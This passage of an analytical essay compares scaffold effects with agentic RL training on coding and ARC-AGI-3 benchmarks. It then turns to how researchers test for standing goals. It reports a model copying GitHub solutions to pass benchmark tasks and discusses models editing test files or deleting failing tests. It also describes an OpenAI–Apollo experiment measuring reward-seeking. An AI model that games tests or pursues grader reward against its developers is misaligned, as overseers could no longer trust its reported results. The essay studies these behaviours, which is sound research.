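Ríos-García and colleagues also tried a much stronger kind of help, starting some runs with steps copied from an earlier successful run. For predicting properties with machine learning, one or two copied steps were enough to beat the normal success rate. For identifying a substance or planning a chemical synthesis, the copied steps helped only if they made up nearly the whole solution. A scaffold may be able to guide a model toward the right approach, but it seems a poor substitute for an ability the model lacks.

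Results on open-ended research fit this, though they separate the effects of model and scaffold less clearly. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) gave a GPT-5 agent the starting code of five prize-winning AI papers without the papers' own methods. The agent beat the existing methods in only 1 of 15 runs. Two commercial products, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, were similarly unreliable. Each product combines a different model with a different scaffold, so these results show only that neither combination solved the problem.

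### Similar scores at different prices

A scaffold may affect the cost of running a model even if it doesn't change the score. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For each model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between any two scaffolds. With only 50 tasks, the largest gap is consistent with a true difference of anywhere from 0 to 18 points.

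The difference in token use was far greater. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and providers charge by the token. With Qwen, the scaffold Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode used about 1,150,000, or 41 times as many. OpenCode used far more tokens per turn but did not take many more turns.

The exact ratio is doubtful, however. Goose's figure is roughly 13,000 tokens per attempt, or a little over 700 per turn. That seems too low, because scaffolds normally resend the conversation history on every turn, and 700 tokens would barely hold the instructions. Goose also reports only a total, which makes the count hard to check, and Vats and Golev acknowledge that part of the gap may come from differences in accounting. Dan and colleagues found a much smaller effect. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent,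 while GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in every scaffold.

Even halving the cost of a run matters to a firm that pays for millions of them, so firms have a reason to keep working on scaffolds after success rates have levelled off. But cheaper runs don't give firms a reason to train a model on outcomes, and they aren't evidence of what happens inside the model.

### When the scaffold does not suit the model

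Although the average effects are small, some individual ones are very large. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents 39 tasks, each of which was to reproduce a result from a scientific paper using its code and data. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of them in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own scaffold, but only 51.3% in a scaffold called CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.6 did better in CORE-Agent, where it solved every task, than in Anthropic's own Claude Code (92.3%) or in OpenCode (82.1%), so GPT-5.4's low score doesn't mean that CORE-Agent is simply a bad scaffold.

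Part of the reason is visible in the logs. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 took its answer from an image of a chart in 56% of runs, compared with 1% in Codex CLI. Reading a chart usually worked after the paper's code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the model had abandoned the code and used the chart as a fallback. CORE-Agent made it easy to rely on charts, and GPT-5.4 did so more often than Opus 4.6.

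Opus 4.6 looks almost twice as good as the other model when both are tested in CORE-Agent, but the two look about equal when each is tested in its developer's scaffold. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the effects of model and scaffold are "not cleanly separable", which is right for these results. Each task was run only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a gap of 44 points is far too large to be noise.

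Scores on public leaderboards also vary widely with the scaffold. Guo and colleagues examined the 20 models that had results in at least three scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. The median gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 13.6 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores ranged from 59.4% to 80.2%. But anyone can submit an entry, and the gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of entries. Developers also adjust their scaffolds to the test. For both reasons, a typical customer who switched scaffolds would probably gain less than 13.6 points.

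Changing the model had a larger effect on the same test. In a scaffold called Terminus 2, GPT-5 scored 35.2%, GPT-5.2 scored 54.0% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7%.

### What models have taken over

Scaffolds seem to have mattered more for older models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real Python projects, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved from 33.6% to 53.6%, depending on the scaffold. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, Guo and colleagues report a range of 73.2% to 77.6% among scaffolds from outside Anthropic.

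The narrower range overstates the scaffold's effect, because the lowest figure belongs to Opus 4 and the others to Opus 4.5. With Opus 4.5 alone, OpenHands solved 388 problems and mini-swe-agent solved 384, although OpenHands is a rich environment with file editing and web browsing and mini-swe-agent is about 100 lines of code. These comparisons are rough, because the entries also used different settings for how long the models reasoned.

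Dan and colleagues report that the benchmark has weak tests, fixes that models may have memorised, and copies of repositories whose history contained the solution. If some of the remaining problems have faulty tests, those tests alone will cause good scaffolds to get similar scores below 100%. A scaffold with web access might also score well because it makes cheating easier. While preparing SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks.

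Even so, more recent evidence also suggests that models now do some of the work that scaffolds used to do. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives results for one model in eight scaffold configurations, with everything else unchanged. The model solved between 65.5% and 74.2% of the tasks on one coding benchmark and between 84.1% and 90.6% on another. On both, two of the simplest configurations, mini-swe-agent and the minimal mode of DeepSeek's own scaffold, scored highest. DeepSeek attributes this robustness to the variety of environments and tool formats in its training data. The figures are DeepSeek's own, and it did not compare the model with one trained on less varied data.

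Dan and colleagues' logs show that some of an agent's behavior comes from the model rather than the scaffold. In every scaffold, GLM-5.3 spent between 30% and 58% of its time testing, building and checking code, while Inkling spent between 42% and 51% of its time reading and searching. Runs that tested the code after the last edit had roughly twice the odds of success. Earlier scaffolds such as PatchPilot made the model reproduce the bug, locate it, repair it and validate the repair. PatchPilot is less useful for a model that takes these steps unprompted.

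The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes how chain-of-thought prompting moved into models. Users first told models to reason step by step, and developers later built that behavior into the models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, expects the best ideas from scaffolds to be built into models too.

A model can take over only some of the scaffold's work. It can learn when to run a test, but it still needs a computer to run it on. Training also cannot let it recall something the software has deleted.

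### Memory on ARC-AGI-3

The largest recent scaffold effect seems to come from software that deletes too much. ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's latest test, consists of games in which the player has to work out the rules and the aim without instructions. The score on each level depends on how many actions the system needs compared with a human. A system that needs ten times as many gets 1%.

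In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, for $19,000.

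Better memory did more for Astra than extra thinking. It scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning switched off, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That is 34 points higher than its score with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. At that setting there can't have been much reasoning to preserve, so most of the benefit probably came from keeping a usable record of the game.

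OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two settings in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) are retaining reasoning and condensing old conversation. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives Sol's scores as 7.8% in the official harness and 38.3% with both settings on. Tripling to 38.3% implies a starting score of about 13%, so OpenAI was probably not measuring from the official score.

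| ARC-AGI-3 score | Official harness | Reasoning kept and conversation condensed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Changing the harness adds 31 points for Sol and slightly more, 37, for Astra, the better model. Changing the model adds 55 points in the official harness and 62 with the extra memory. OpenAI produced the 38.3% figure itself, so the conditions may not match ARC Prize's exactly, but both effects are too large for some mismatch to explain them away.

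The gap is the strongest evidence that the scaffold is more than a minor detail, but it is weaker evidence that scaffolding can replace a capable model. ARC Prize reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, written in its own shorthand. The model worked out the rules, and the harness determined how much of that work the model could still use a hundred moves later.

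A scaffold can also contain knowledge that its human authors worked out, and that knowledge transfers poorly. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which, with a handmade harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, therefore rejects harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to all of a provider's customers.

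Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, says that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% using it, compared with an official score of 30.16%. This would be the most impressive result of all if it held up, but it is a vendor's figure for its own product. How much we can learn from it about scaffolding in general depends on whether the harness contains anything tailored to these games, which is Chollet's question.

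### Scaffolds that a search improves

So far people have written the scaffolds, but software can do some of this too. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at Sakana AI, the University of British Columbia and elsewhere described in 2025, starts with a simple coding agent whose model never changes. The agent edits its own scaffold's code, and the system tests the new version on programming problems and archives it if it still works. The system then picks a version from the archive and repeats the process. This raised the agent's score on a set of SWE-bench problems from 20% to 50%. That is a large gain for a frozen model, though people had reached similar scores by writing scaffolds for the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

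Meta-Harness, a more recent system, also searches over scaffold designs. Guo and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in the scaffold Meta-Harness produced and 58.0% in Claude Code. However, the same model scored 74.7% in another scaffold, Terminus-KIRA, so the advantage over the next-best option was less than two points. The Meta-Harness scaffold also fed the model a median of 755,000 tokens per attempt, compared with 79,000 for Terminus 2, a simpler scaffold that scored 62.9%.

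These systems are an alternative to agentic training. They select for outcomes, as reinforcement learning does, but the results end up in code and prompts that people can read. If the search found that deleting a failing test raises the score, a developer might be able to see the trick in the scaffold, but would have a much harder time finding it in a model's weights. Firms that rent a model and cannot retrain it can also use this method.

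The main limitation of searching for a better scaffold around a frozen model is that, like agentic training, it needs many tasks that a computer can score. A developer who has such tasks and owns the weights can do both, by searching for a better scaffold, collecting the successful runs and training the model on them, much as AlphaGo Zero's developers trained its network on moves that the search preferred. Scaffold search could therefore delay agentic training at some firms and supply the training data for it at others. The search might also learn the quirks of its benchmark and fail elsewhere, as the hand-made harness did when it scored 0% on an unfamiliar game.

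### What a model effect contains

In most of these comparisons, a better model improves the results more than a better scaffold does. Developers have been giving newer models more agentic training, but newer models usually differ from older ones in many other ways too, so the comparisons don't clearly support the training claim.

On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, DeepSeek's older V4-Flash solved 54.4% of the tasks and V4.1-Flash solved 74.2%. This gain of about 20 points is more than twice the gap between V4.1-Flash's scores with its best and worst scaffolds. But the newer model is also considerably larger and has a different architecture, and DeepSeek changed the text and images used in pretraining and increased the number of tasks and attempts in reinforcement learning. Nobody can tell from the two scores how many points each change added. A larger model pretrained on better text might have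 gained most of them without extra practice at acting.

Another comparison is weak evidence that the practice mattered. DeepSeek says that before the later stages of training, V4.1-Flash was roughly as good as the larger V4-Pro at knowledge, reasoning and coding. After those stages, V4.1-Flash solved 74.2% of the DeepSWE tasks, while V4-Pro solved 62.7%. Something in the later training may explain the difference. But "roughly as good" is DeepSeek's own judgement, and the later training mixed reinforcement learning with expert examples and imitation of more than 40 other models.

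The comparison between Sol and Astra has the same problem. Even if scaffolds made no difference and the model accounted for the whole gain, that gain could come entirely from scale and from learning to predict text, which would make the training claim false for that kind of work. A large scaffold effect would not refute the claim, because a scaffold may help most when the model was trained to work in one. Separating these possibilities requires the matched pair described earlier, two copies of a model that differ only in agentic training.

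## How much of the gain comes from training on agentic tasks

Several developers have published scores for the same model before and after agentic training, which is close to the matched pair that the scaffold comparisons lack. Most reported gains are between 5 and 20 percentage points. Researchers disagree about whether the training teaches a model anything new.

### From attempts to new weights

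Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, describe a fairly typical recipe. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, on 1,700 programming tasks. For each task that asks for a change to a software project, the training works like this:

1. An isolated computer holds a copy of the project, and the model receives a written request for the change.
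2. The model attempts the task eight times in a simple scaffold. Its output is partly random, so the attempts differ.
3. When an attempt ends, a grader runs tests that the model could not see. The score is the fraction of the requested changes that work, but it drops to zero if the attempt broke something that worked before.
4. An algorithm compares each attempt's score with the scores of the other seven.
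5. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that the text the model wrote in above-average attempts becomes more likely, and the text it wrote in below-average attempts becomes less likely.

The comparison uses the formula

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma}$$

where R_i is the score of attempt i, and R̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group. Take a group of only four attempts. One makes every requested change, two make half of them, and the last makes all of them but breaks an old feature. Their scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which gives values of A of about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The update therefore encourages what the model did in the first attempt, discourages what it did in the last, and ignores the other two.

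Every action in an attempt gets the same value, so training reinforces a pointless search in a successful attempt as much as the edit that fixed the bug. Over thousands of attempts, useful actions should appear more often in the successful ones, but this is a crude way to find out which step mattered.

The method also needs the model to succeed sometimes. If the grader only passes or fails each attempt, and the model passes with probability q, all eight attempts get the same score with probability

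$$q^8 + (1-q)^8$$

and the group then has no effect on the weights. This happens 43% of the time when q is 10%, and more than 99% of the time when q is 0.1%. Partial credit helps because it can rank attempts that all fail. But a model that makes no progress on a task at all has nothing to learn from it.

### One model before and after

Mehta and colleagues tested the model on six benchmarks before and after this training.

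| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% |

The gains also appear in scaffolds other than the one used in training, which offered only a command line. The researchers ran Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Terminus 2 and SWE-Marathon in Claude Code, whose tools and prompts differ from those of the training scaffold. SWE-Marathon tasks require building complete systems, which can take hours, much longer than any of the training tasks. The trained model also finished in fewer steps, with the median DeepSWE run falling from 150 to 98.

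Some of these numbers are uncertain. The SWE-Marathon gain is only four tasks, from one solved to five. The "before" score on DeepSWE comes from a public leaderboard, but the same model scored 26.5% when Mehta and colleagues ran it, a difference of more than four points with no change to the model. All three authors work at Surge AI, which built the training tasks and has an interest in showing that they work. Still, taken together, the gains across the benchmarks are too large to be chance.

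Reports from model developers show gains of similar size. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that during reinforcement learning, the larger of two models rose from 58.4 to 72.6 on DeepSWE, at a cost of $2.6 million, and the smaller rose from 48.7 to 65.7, at a cost of $0.9 million. *SWE-Universe* (2026) reports that a much smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, rose from about 32% to 42% on a multilingual coding benchmark, though 42% was its peak during training and so slightly overstates the gain.

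These starting points already included some agentic training. Xiaomi had trained its models on records of agents at work before reinforcement learning. Moonshot AI used large amounts of agentic data and reinforcement learning for Kimi K2, an earlier model in the series that Mehta and colleagues worked on. The scores therefore measure the effect of additional agentic training, and the total effect is probably larger.

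Training can also make a model worse. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), an expert-built training recipe raised the score of GLM-4.7-Flash from 0.384 to about 0.54. The trained model solved 37 tasks that the original had failed, but it failed 12 that the original had solved. AI agents in the benchmark also devised their own recipes, and one of these lowered the score to 0.182. So a firm that buys tasks and trains a model on them can't count on getting a better agent.

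### A gain that stayed inside the scaffold

A higher score after training might mean that the model now programs better, or only that it has learned to operate the scaffold. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) reports a case that looks mostly like learning to operate the scaffold.

Shibaev and colleagues studied SWE-agent-LM, two open models trained to imitate records of agents repairing software. This training had raised the larger model, with 32 billion parameters, from 7.0% to 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Nearly half of that benchmark comes from Django, a framework for building websites, so they wrote new tests from Django's code. In one test, they removed a method (a named block of code) from a file and had the model rewrite it from a description.

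| Methods written correctly | In the scaffold, 10 steps | No scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Raw 7B model | 0.0% | 52.9% |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 24.5% | 5.9% |
| Raw 32B model | 8.6% | 64.1% |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 39.6% | 66.6% |

Training raised the 32B model's score by 31 points with the scaffold and by 2.5 points, or nine methods out of 359, without the scaffold. On three other tests without a scaffold, the model scored 3 to 7 points lower than it did before training.

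The two columns cover slightly different tasks. Without a scaffold, the prompt included the file where the method belonged. In the scaffold, the model was given only the file's location and had to open it, write the method and submit the result. The raw 32B model could write most of the methods when the prompt included the file, so its 8.6% in the scaffold mainly reflects trouble with the other steps. Training reduced that trouble but didn't make the model much better at writing the code.

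Even the trained model needed many steps. When allowed 75 instead of 10, it scored 63.5%, about the same as the raw model scored in a single answer. Shibaev and colleagues conclude that running out of steps was probably the main cause of failure under the 10-step limit. They lacked the resources to run the raw model for 75 steps, so how much of its disadvantage would have remained is unknown.

The 7B model is a more extreme example of the same thing. Training made the model so specialized to its usual scaffold that it failed at a task it could do before, because it often wrapped its answers in markers meant for that scaffold, which the test could not read.

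A model that can use a scaffold well is still worth money, because an agent that can't find the right file is useless however well it writes code. But a firm could get some of the same benefit from a scaffold that opens the file for the model, and a customer who switched scaffolds might lose the benefit.

The Kimi results are better evidence of a general gain, because they held up in unfamiliar scaffolds. Mehta and colleagues read pairs of runs on tasks that only the trained model solved. The original model had often dropped a requirement, tested only the cases its own code handled, broken an existing feature or relied on something it had not checked. The trained model had learned to avoid these mistakes, a skill that should be useful in any scaffold.

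The difference between the two studies might come from reinforcement learning, which Mehta and colleagues used and SWE-agent-LM's developers did not. Shibaev and colleagues' other results fit this idea. Of the seven trained models they tested, only DeepSWE-Preview, which was trained with reinforcement learning alone, improved on most of the tests without a scaffold. (It is unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark.) But its largest gain was 4.5 points, and it started from a different model than the other six. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), also from Xiaomi, says that reinforcement learning on coding tasks carried over to mathematics and general reasoning, but this is again the developer's own claim.

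Imitation can match or beat reinforcement learning on ordinary benchmark scores. DeepSWE-Preview used reinforcement learning to raise Qwen3-32B from 23.0% to 42.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* reports 59.4% after training the same starting model to imitate records from a set of 258,000 tested agent runs. The two projects may have used different scaffolds, so the 17-point gap is only a rough guide. Imitation also counts as agentic training if the developer selects records by whether the run succeeded, because the outcomes of actions still determine what the model learns.

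### New ability or easier access to old ability

Reinforcement learning reinforces behavior the model already produces occasionally. Some researchers therefore think that it only makes existing abilities more reliable. To test this, they give the model without this training many attempts at each problem and check whether it matches the trained model.

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

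$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Training can make a model more reliable while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. For example, a model might solve each of two test problems 10% of the time before training. After training, it might solve the first 60% of the time and never solve the second. Its average score on a single attempt would triple, from 10% to 30%. But with 50 attempts per problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would still solve only one.

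Researchers do not know p, so they estimate pass@k from a larger number of runs. If c of n runs succeed, the estimate is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For example, if 2 of 10 runs succeed, 56 of the 120 possible sets of three runs contain no success, so pass@3 is about 53%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the pattern of the two-problem example in real models. They tested models on mathematics, programming and image interpretation, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics test, an original 32B model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

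With that many attempts, a model might reach the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems in one test. The original model had solved 25 of these problems, and had reasoned validly at least once on 24 of them. They conclude that the original models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models use.

Karan and Du's *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) draws similar ability out of a model without further training. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. Their method raises these probabilities to a power and rescales them, which favours answers that were already likely. With a power of 4, for instance, two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40% end up at about 84% and 16%. Computing this exactly is infeasible for long answers, so the algorithm approximates it by repeatedly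 revising parts of a draft. On reasoning problems, single answers chosen this way were about as good as those from a model trained with reinforcement learning, and sometimes better.

If this worked for agents, a firm could skip the training and spend more computation on each answer instead. That would save money on a model that few people use. With enough customers, though, paying for the training once costs less than paying for extra computation on every answer. An agent also cannot always revise its earlier choices, because it may already have sent an email or deleted a file.

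### What changes on long tasks

Yue and colleagues studied problems that a model answers in one go, and suggested that training with many rounds of interaction might produce different results. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this with a 7B model that could search a small collection of documents. The most interesting questions need two searches in sequence. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the model must first identify the director.

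The original model solved 77 of 100 such questions at least once in 64 attempts at each. It solved 81 after reinforcement learning and 73 after imitating expert solutions to the same training problems. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning "genuinely enlarges" what an agent can do.

That claim is too strong for a difference of four questions. The trained model gained five questions and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems, which the training did not cover, it gained three and lost three. Failing 64 times also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since a model that succeeds 1% of the time would fail all 64 attempts more than half the time. The comparison with imitation is more convincing, because the model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the model trained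 by imitation missed, and missed only one that the other solved.

Zhai and colleagues' explanation of the gain also sounds a lot like the view they reject. They say the training makes the model use more of the existing strategies that more often lead to a correct answer.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, offers a little more evidence. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that both the average score and the best score from several attempts improved during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. If the training had only made the model more consistent, the average should have risen while the best score stayed about the same.

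Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, examine which part of a long task the training improves. On four kinds of interactive task, the trained models stayed ahead of the original models as the number of attempts grew. But their lead shrank when the researchers allowed fewer turns per attempt, and on some tasks it disappeared or reversed.

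To find out why, the researchers put a 4B model and its trained copy in identical situations and scored each one's next action. The trained copy chose the better action in only 46.8% of situations on a programming task and 42.8% in FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid safely. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before the model's turn, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. When both versions carried on from the same mistakes in the programming task, the trained copy succeeded 38.5% of the time and the original 22.9%.

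This is what Gwern's argument about gaps in human data predicts, since imitation gives a model little practice with its own mistakes.

Better recovery from mistakes can account for a large gain on a long task. Suppose a job has 20 steps and an agent has a 10% chance of making a mistake at each step. If any mistake ruins the job, the agent finishes about 12% of the time. If it learns to repair three quarters of its mistakes, it finishes about 60% of the time, even though its error rate per step is unchanged. The repairs take extra turns, which would explain why the advantage disappears when the agent has few turns.

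Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts one allows. Zhu and colleagues found that most of the trained model's individual actions were fairly likely under the original model, but that complete runs were far more likely under the trained model. Given enough attempts, the original might produce the same sequences. On a long enough task, that could take millions of attempts, and a customer would say the original model can't do the task.

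Several attempts at a problem help only if someone can tell which one succeeded. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) reports that DeepSWE-Preview solved 42.2% of problems in one attempt and 71.0% in at least one of 16. With extra computation at the time of use, the system reached 59%, a good improvement but still 12 points below the score a perfect judge would get by choosing among 16 attempts.

### Putting the lessons in the prompt

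A developer can also use practice tasks to improve the prompt. A program runs the agent on the tasks, analyzes its failures, rewrites the prompt, and keeps the new version if it scores better.

Some lessons are easy to teach in a prompt. The log of one failed run may be enough to show that the agent never opened the relevant file, and one added sentence can tell it to do so. Reinforcement learning uses only the score from that run, so it takes many attempts to link the low score to the unopened file. The raw 32B model in Shibaev and colleagues' test looks like a good candidate for better instructions, because it could write the methods but not get through the scaffold.

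Other lessons are harder to pass on through instructions. A model told to test its work thoroughly may still choose the wrong tests or stop at the wrong point. A useful control for the Kimi experiment would be to give the original model a prompt listing its four common mistakes. If that closed most of the gap, the training would have added little beyond what a page of instructions could provide.

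The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 points by rewriting only the scaffold, more than any of the reinforcement learning gains above. But it started from a very simple scaffold and used a different model and different tasks.

### What competitors without the training would lose

Xiaomi's figures support the training claim, at least for coding agents. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports scores of 74.0 for Claude Opus 5 and 73.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same version of DeepSWE. Xiaomi's larger model trailed Opus 5 by more than 15 points before reinforcement learning and by less than two afterwards. The test conditions may not match exactly, but only a large difference would change the conclusion.

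Agentic training does not make up for a weak starting model. Kimi K2.7 Code reached 43.4% on DeepSWE after its extra training, while DeepSeek lists Moonshot AI's newer Kimi K3 at 67.5%. A firm with a much better pretrained model could probably beat its competitors with less agentic training. Competition favours firms that combine a strong pretrained model with extensive agentic training, and the largest developers can afford to do so.

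Selling agents also makes the training easier. DeepSeek says it builds training environments from sessions in which its employees and partners used the model, concentrating on cases where the model did badly. Cursor trains in environments that imitate real sessions with its product. A firm with many users therefore learns which tasks its agent fails at, and can train the next version on them. This connects the deployment claim to the training claim more directly than Gwern's essay does.

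The evidence comes almost entirely from programming, and it says much less about work that a computer cannot grade.

### Why a large gain leaves cognition open

Even if agentic training doubled every agent's success rate, the scores would not show how the trained models choose their actions.

The habits that Mehta and colleagues describe could arise because the model represents the finished program and works out what is still missing, or because it has learned to follow something like a checklist whenever it writes code. Either would lead it to reread the request and test the old features before stopping.

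Zhu and colleagues' results even count slightly against the idea that their training improved planning. In FrozenLake, they could calculate exactly how good each move was. If the model had become better at looking ahead, it should have chosen better moves from ordinary positions, but it didn't. It mainly became better at recovering after a mistake, which might only require a set of learned fixes. But this was a very small model in a simple game, and larger models may learn differently.

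The dispute over whether training adds new ability does not settle the matter either. If Yue and colleagues are right that the training mostly draws out existing ability, then any planning in the trained model probably began when it learned to predict text, as Gillen would expect. Competition for better agents would make that planning more reliable but would not be its source. If the training does add ability, that ability could be a planner or a large set of new habits.

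## Whether agentically trained models have goals of their own

Researchers can tell a goal from a habit only by putting a model in a situation where a goal of its own would lead it away from what the user wants. Some have set up such situations deliberately, and one arose by accident at OpenAI in July 2026.

### What would reveal a standing goal

Suppose a coding model edits the test file instead of fixing a booking form's 29 February bug. If the prompt told it to make the test pass, it may only be pursuing a task goal. To check, the developer could ask instead for a working booking form and say that nobody will run the tests. A model with only a task goal should then leave the test file alone, while a model with a standing goal of passing tests might still edit it. The difference should also show up in other scaffolds.

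Persistent behaviour isn't enough to show that a model has a goal, because habits persist too. A model that has learned to edit every test file it sees might do so under any prompt. Psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed behaviour by asking whether the behaviour depends on its outcome. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) explains that habits respond relatively little to how valuable the outcome is. If the model finds out that editing the file would lower its score, it should stop if its goal is to score well, but continue if the editing is a habit.

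Even a clear standing goal might not come from agentic training, so the test again needs a matched pair of models, only one of which was rewarded for outcomes. If the other model edits the file just as often, the cause is probably the prompt or the text that both models learned from.

### How hard a model pursues a given goal

The simplest measurements take a candidate goal and ask how well it fits a system's behaviour. The formal measure behind the mouse and cheese example comes from MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. For a single choice among n actions, it amounts to

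$$G = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log q_\beta(a \mid s)\big] + \log n$$

Here q_β is an imaginary agent that favours actions with higher expected utility, and β is how strongly it favours them. The formula uses the β that best predicts the real system's action a in situation s, and compares those predictions with random guessing. If the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time, the best predictions have an average log probability of −0.50. Random guessing averages −0.69, so G is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has the maximum G of 0.69.

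A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69, because the cheese predicts its behaviour equally well. Researchers can also use the measure to search a class of possible goals, which could help them find a goal that nobody assigned, but they still have to choose the class.

A mouse that wants the cheese but has a poor sense of smell would get a low score. To avoid confusing ability with effort, Everitt and colleagues compare a model's result with what it could achieve if it used all its relevant abilities:

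$$\text{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full use}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy. The researchers tested the model's ability separately by having it estimate one block's height, then simulated the towers that someone with the same accuracy would build. Suppose random choices give towers of 15 cm on average, full use of the model's ability would give 17 cm, and the model's actual towers average 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 0.5.

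Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and every one took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each only once before moving on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that effort is partly a property of the model. Effort also depends on the prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter.

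These scores cover only the goal in the prompt. As Everitt and colleagues point out, training may have also taught the models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model with a lasting preference for finishing quickly would take too few measurements, so a low score on a task goal could be a sign of a standing goal. The study also left out models that reason at length, because they often invented the environment's replies. Developers train those models heavily by reinforcement learning, so the study provides little evidence about the models most relevant to this question.

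### When the grader and the developer disagree

The best evidence on standing goals comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), a joint project of OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They studied whether models try to produce what the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs, will reward. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents the grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. Reward-seeking is usually invisible because the grader usually rewards what the user or developer wants.

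The experiment makes the two conflict:

1. The researchers generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. The other authority might be users or OpenAI's leadership.
2. They train one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents in which the two authorities' preferences are swapped.
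3. They give both copies the same tasks, without stating either preference in the prompt.
4. They compare how often the two copies do the thing in question.

The documents never show an AI acting on the preferences, so the model has no behaviour to copy. The second authority is needed because a model that learns only that graders like a certain style might assume users like it too and adopt it to please them.

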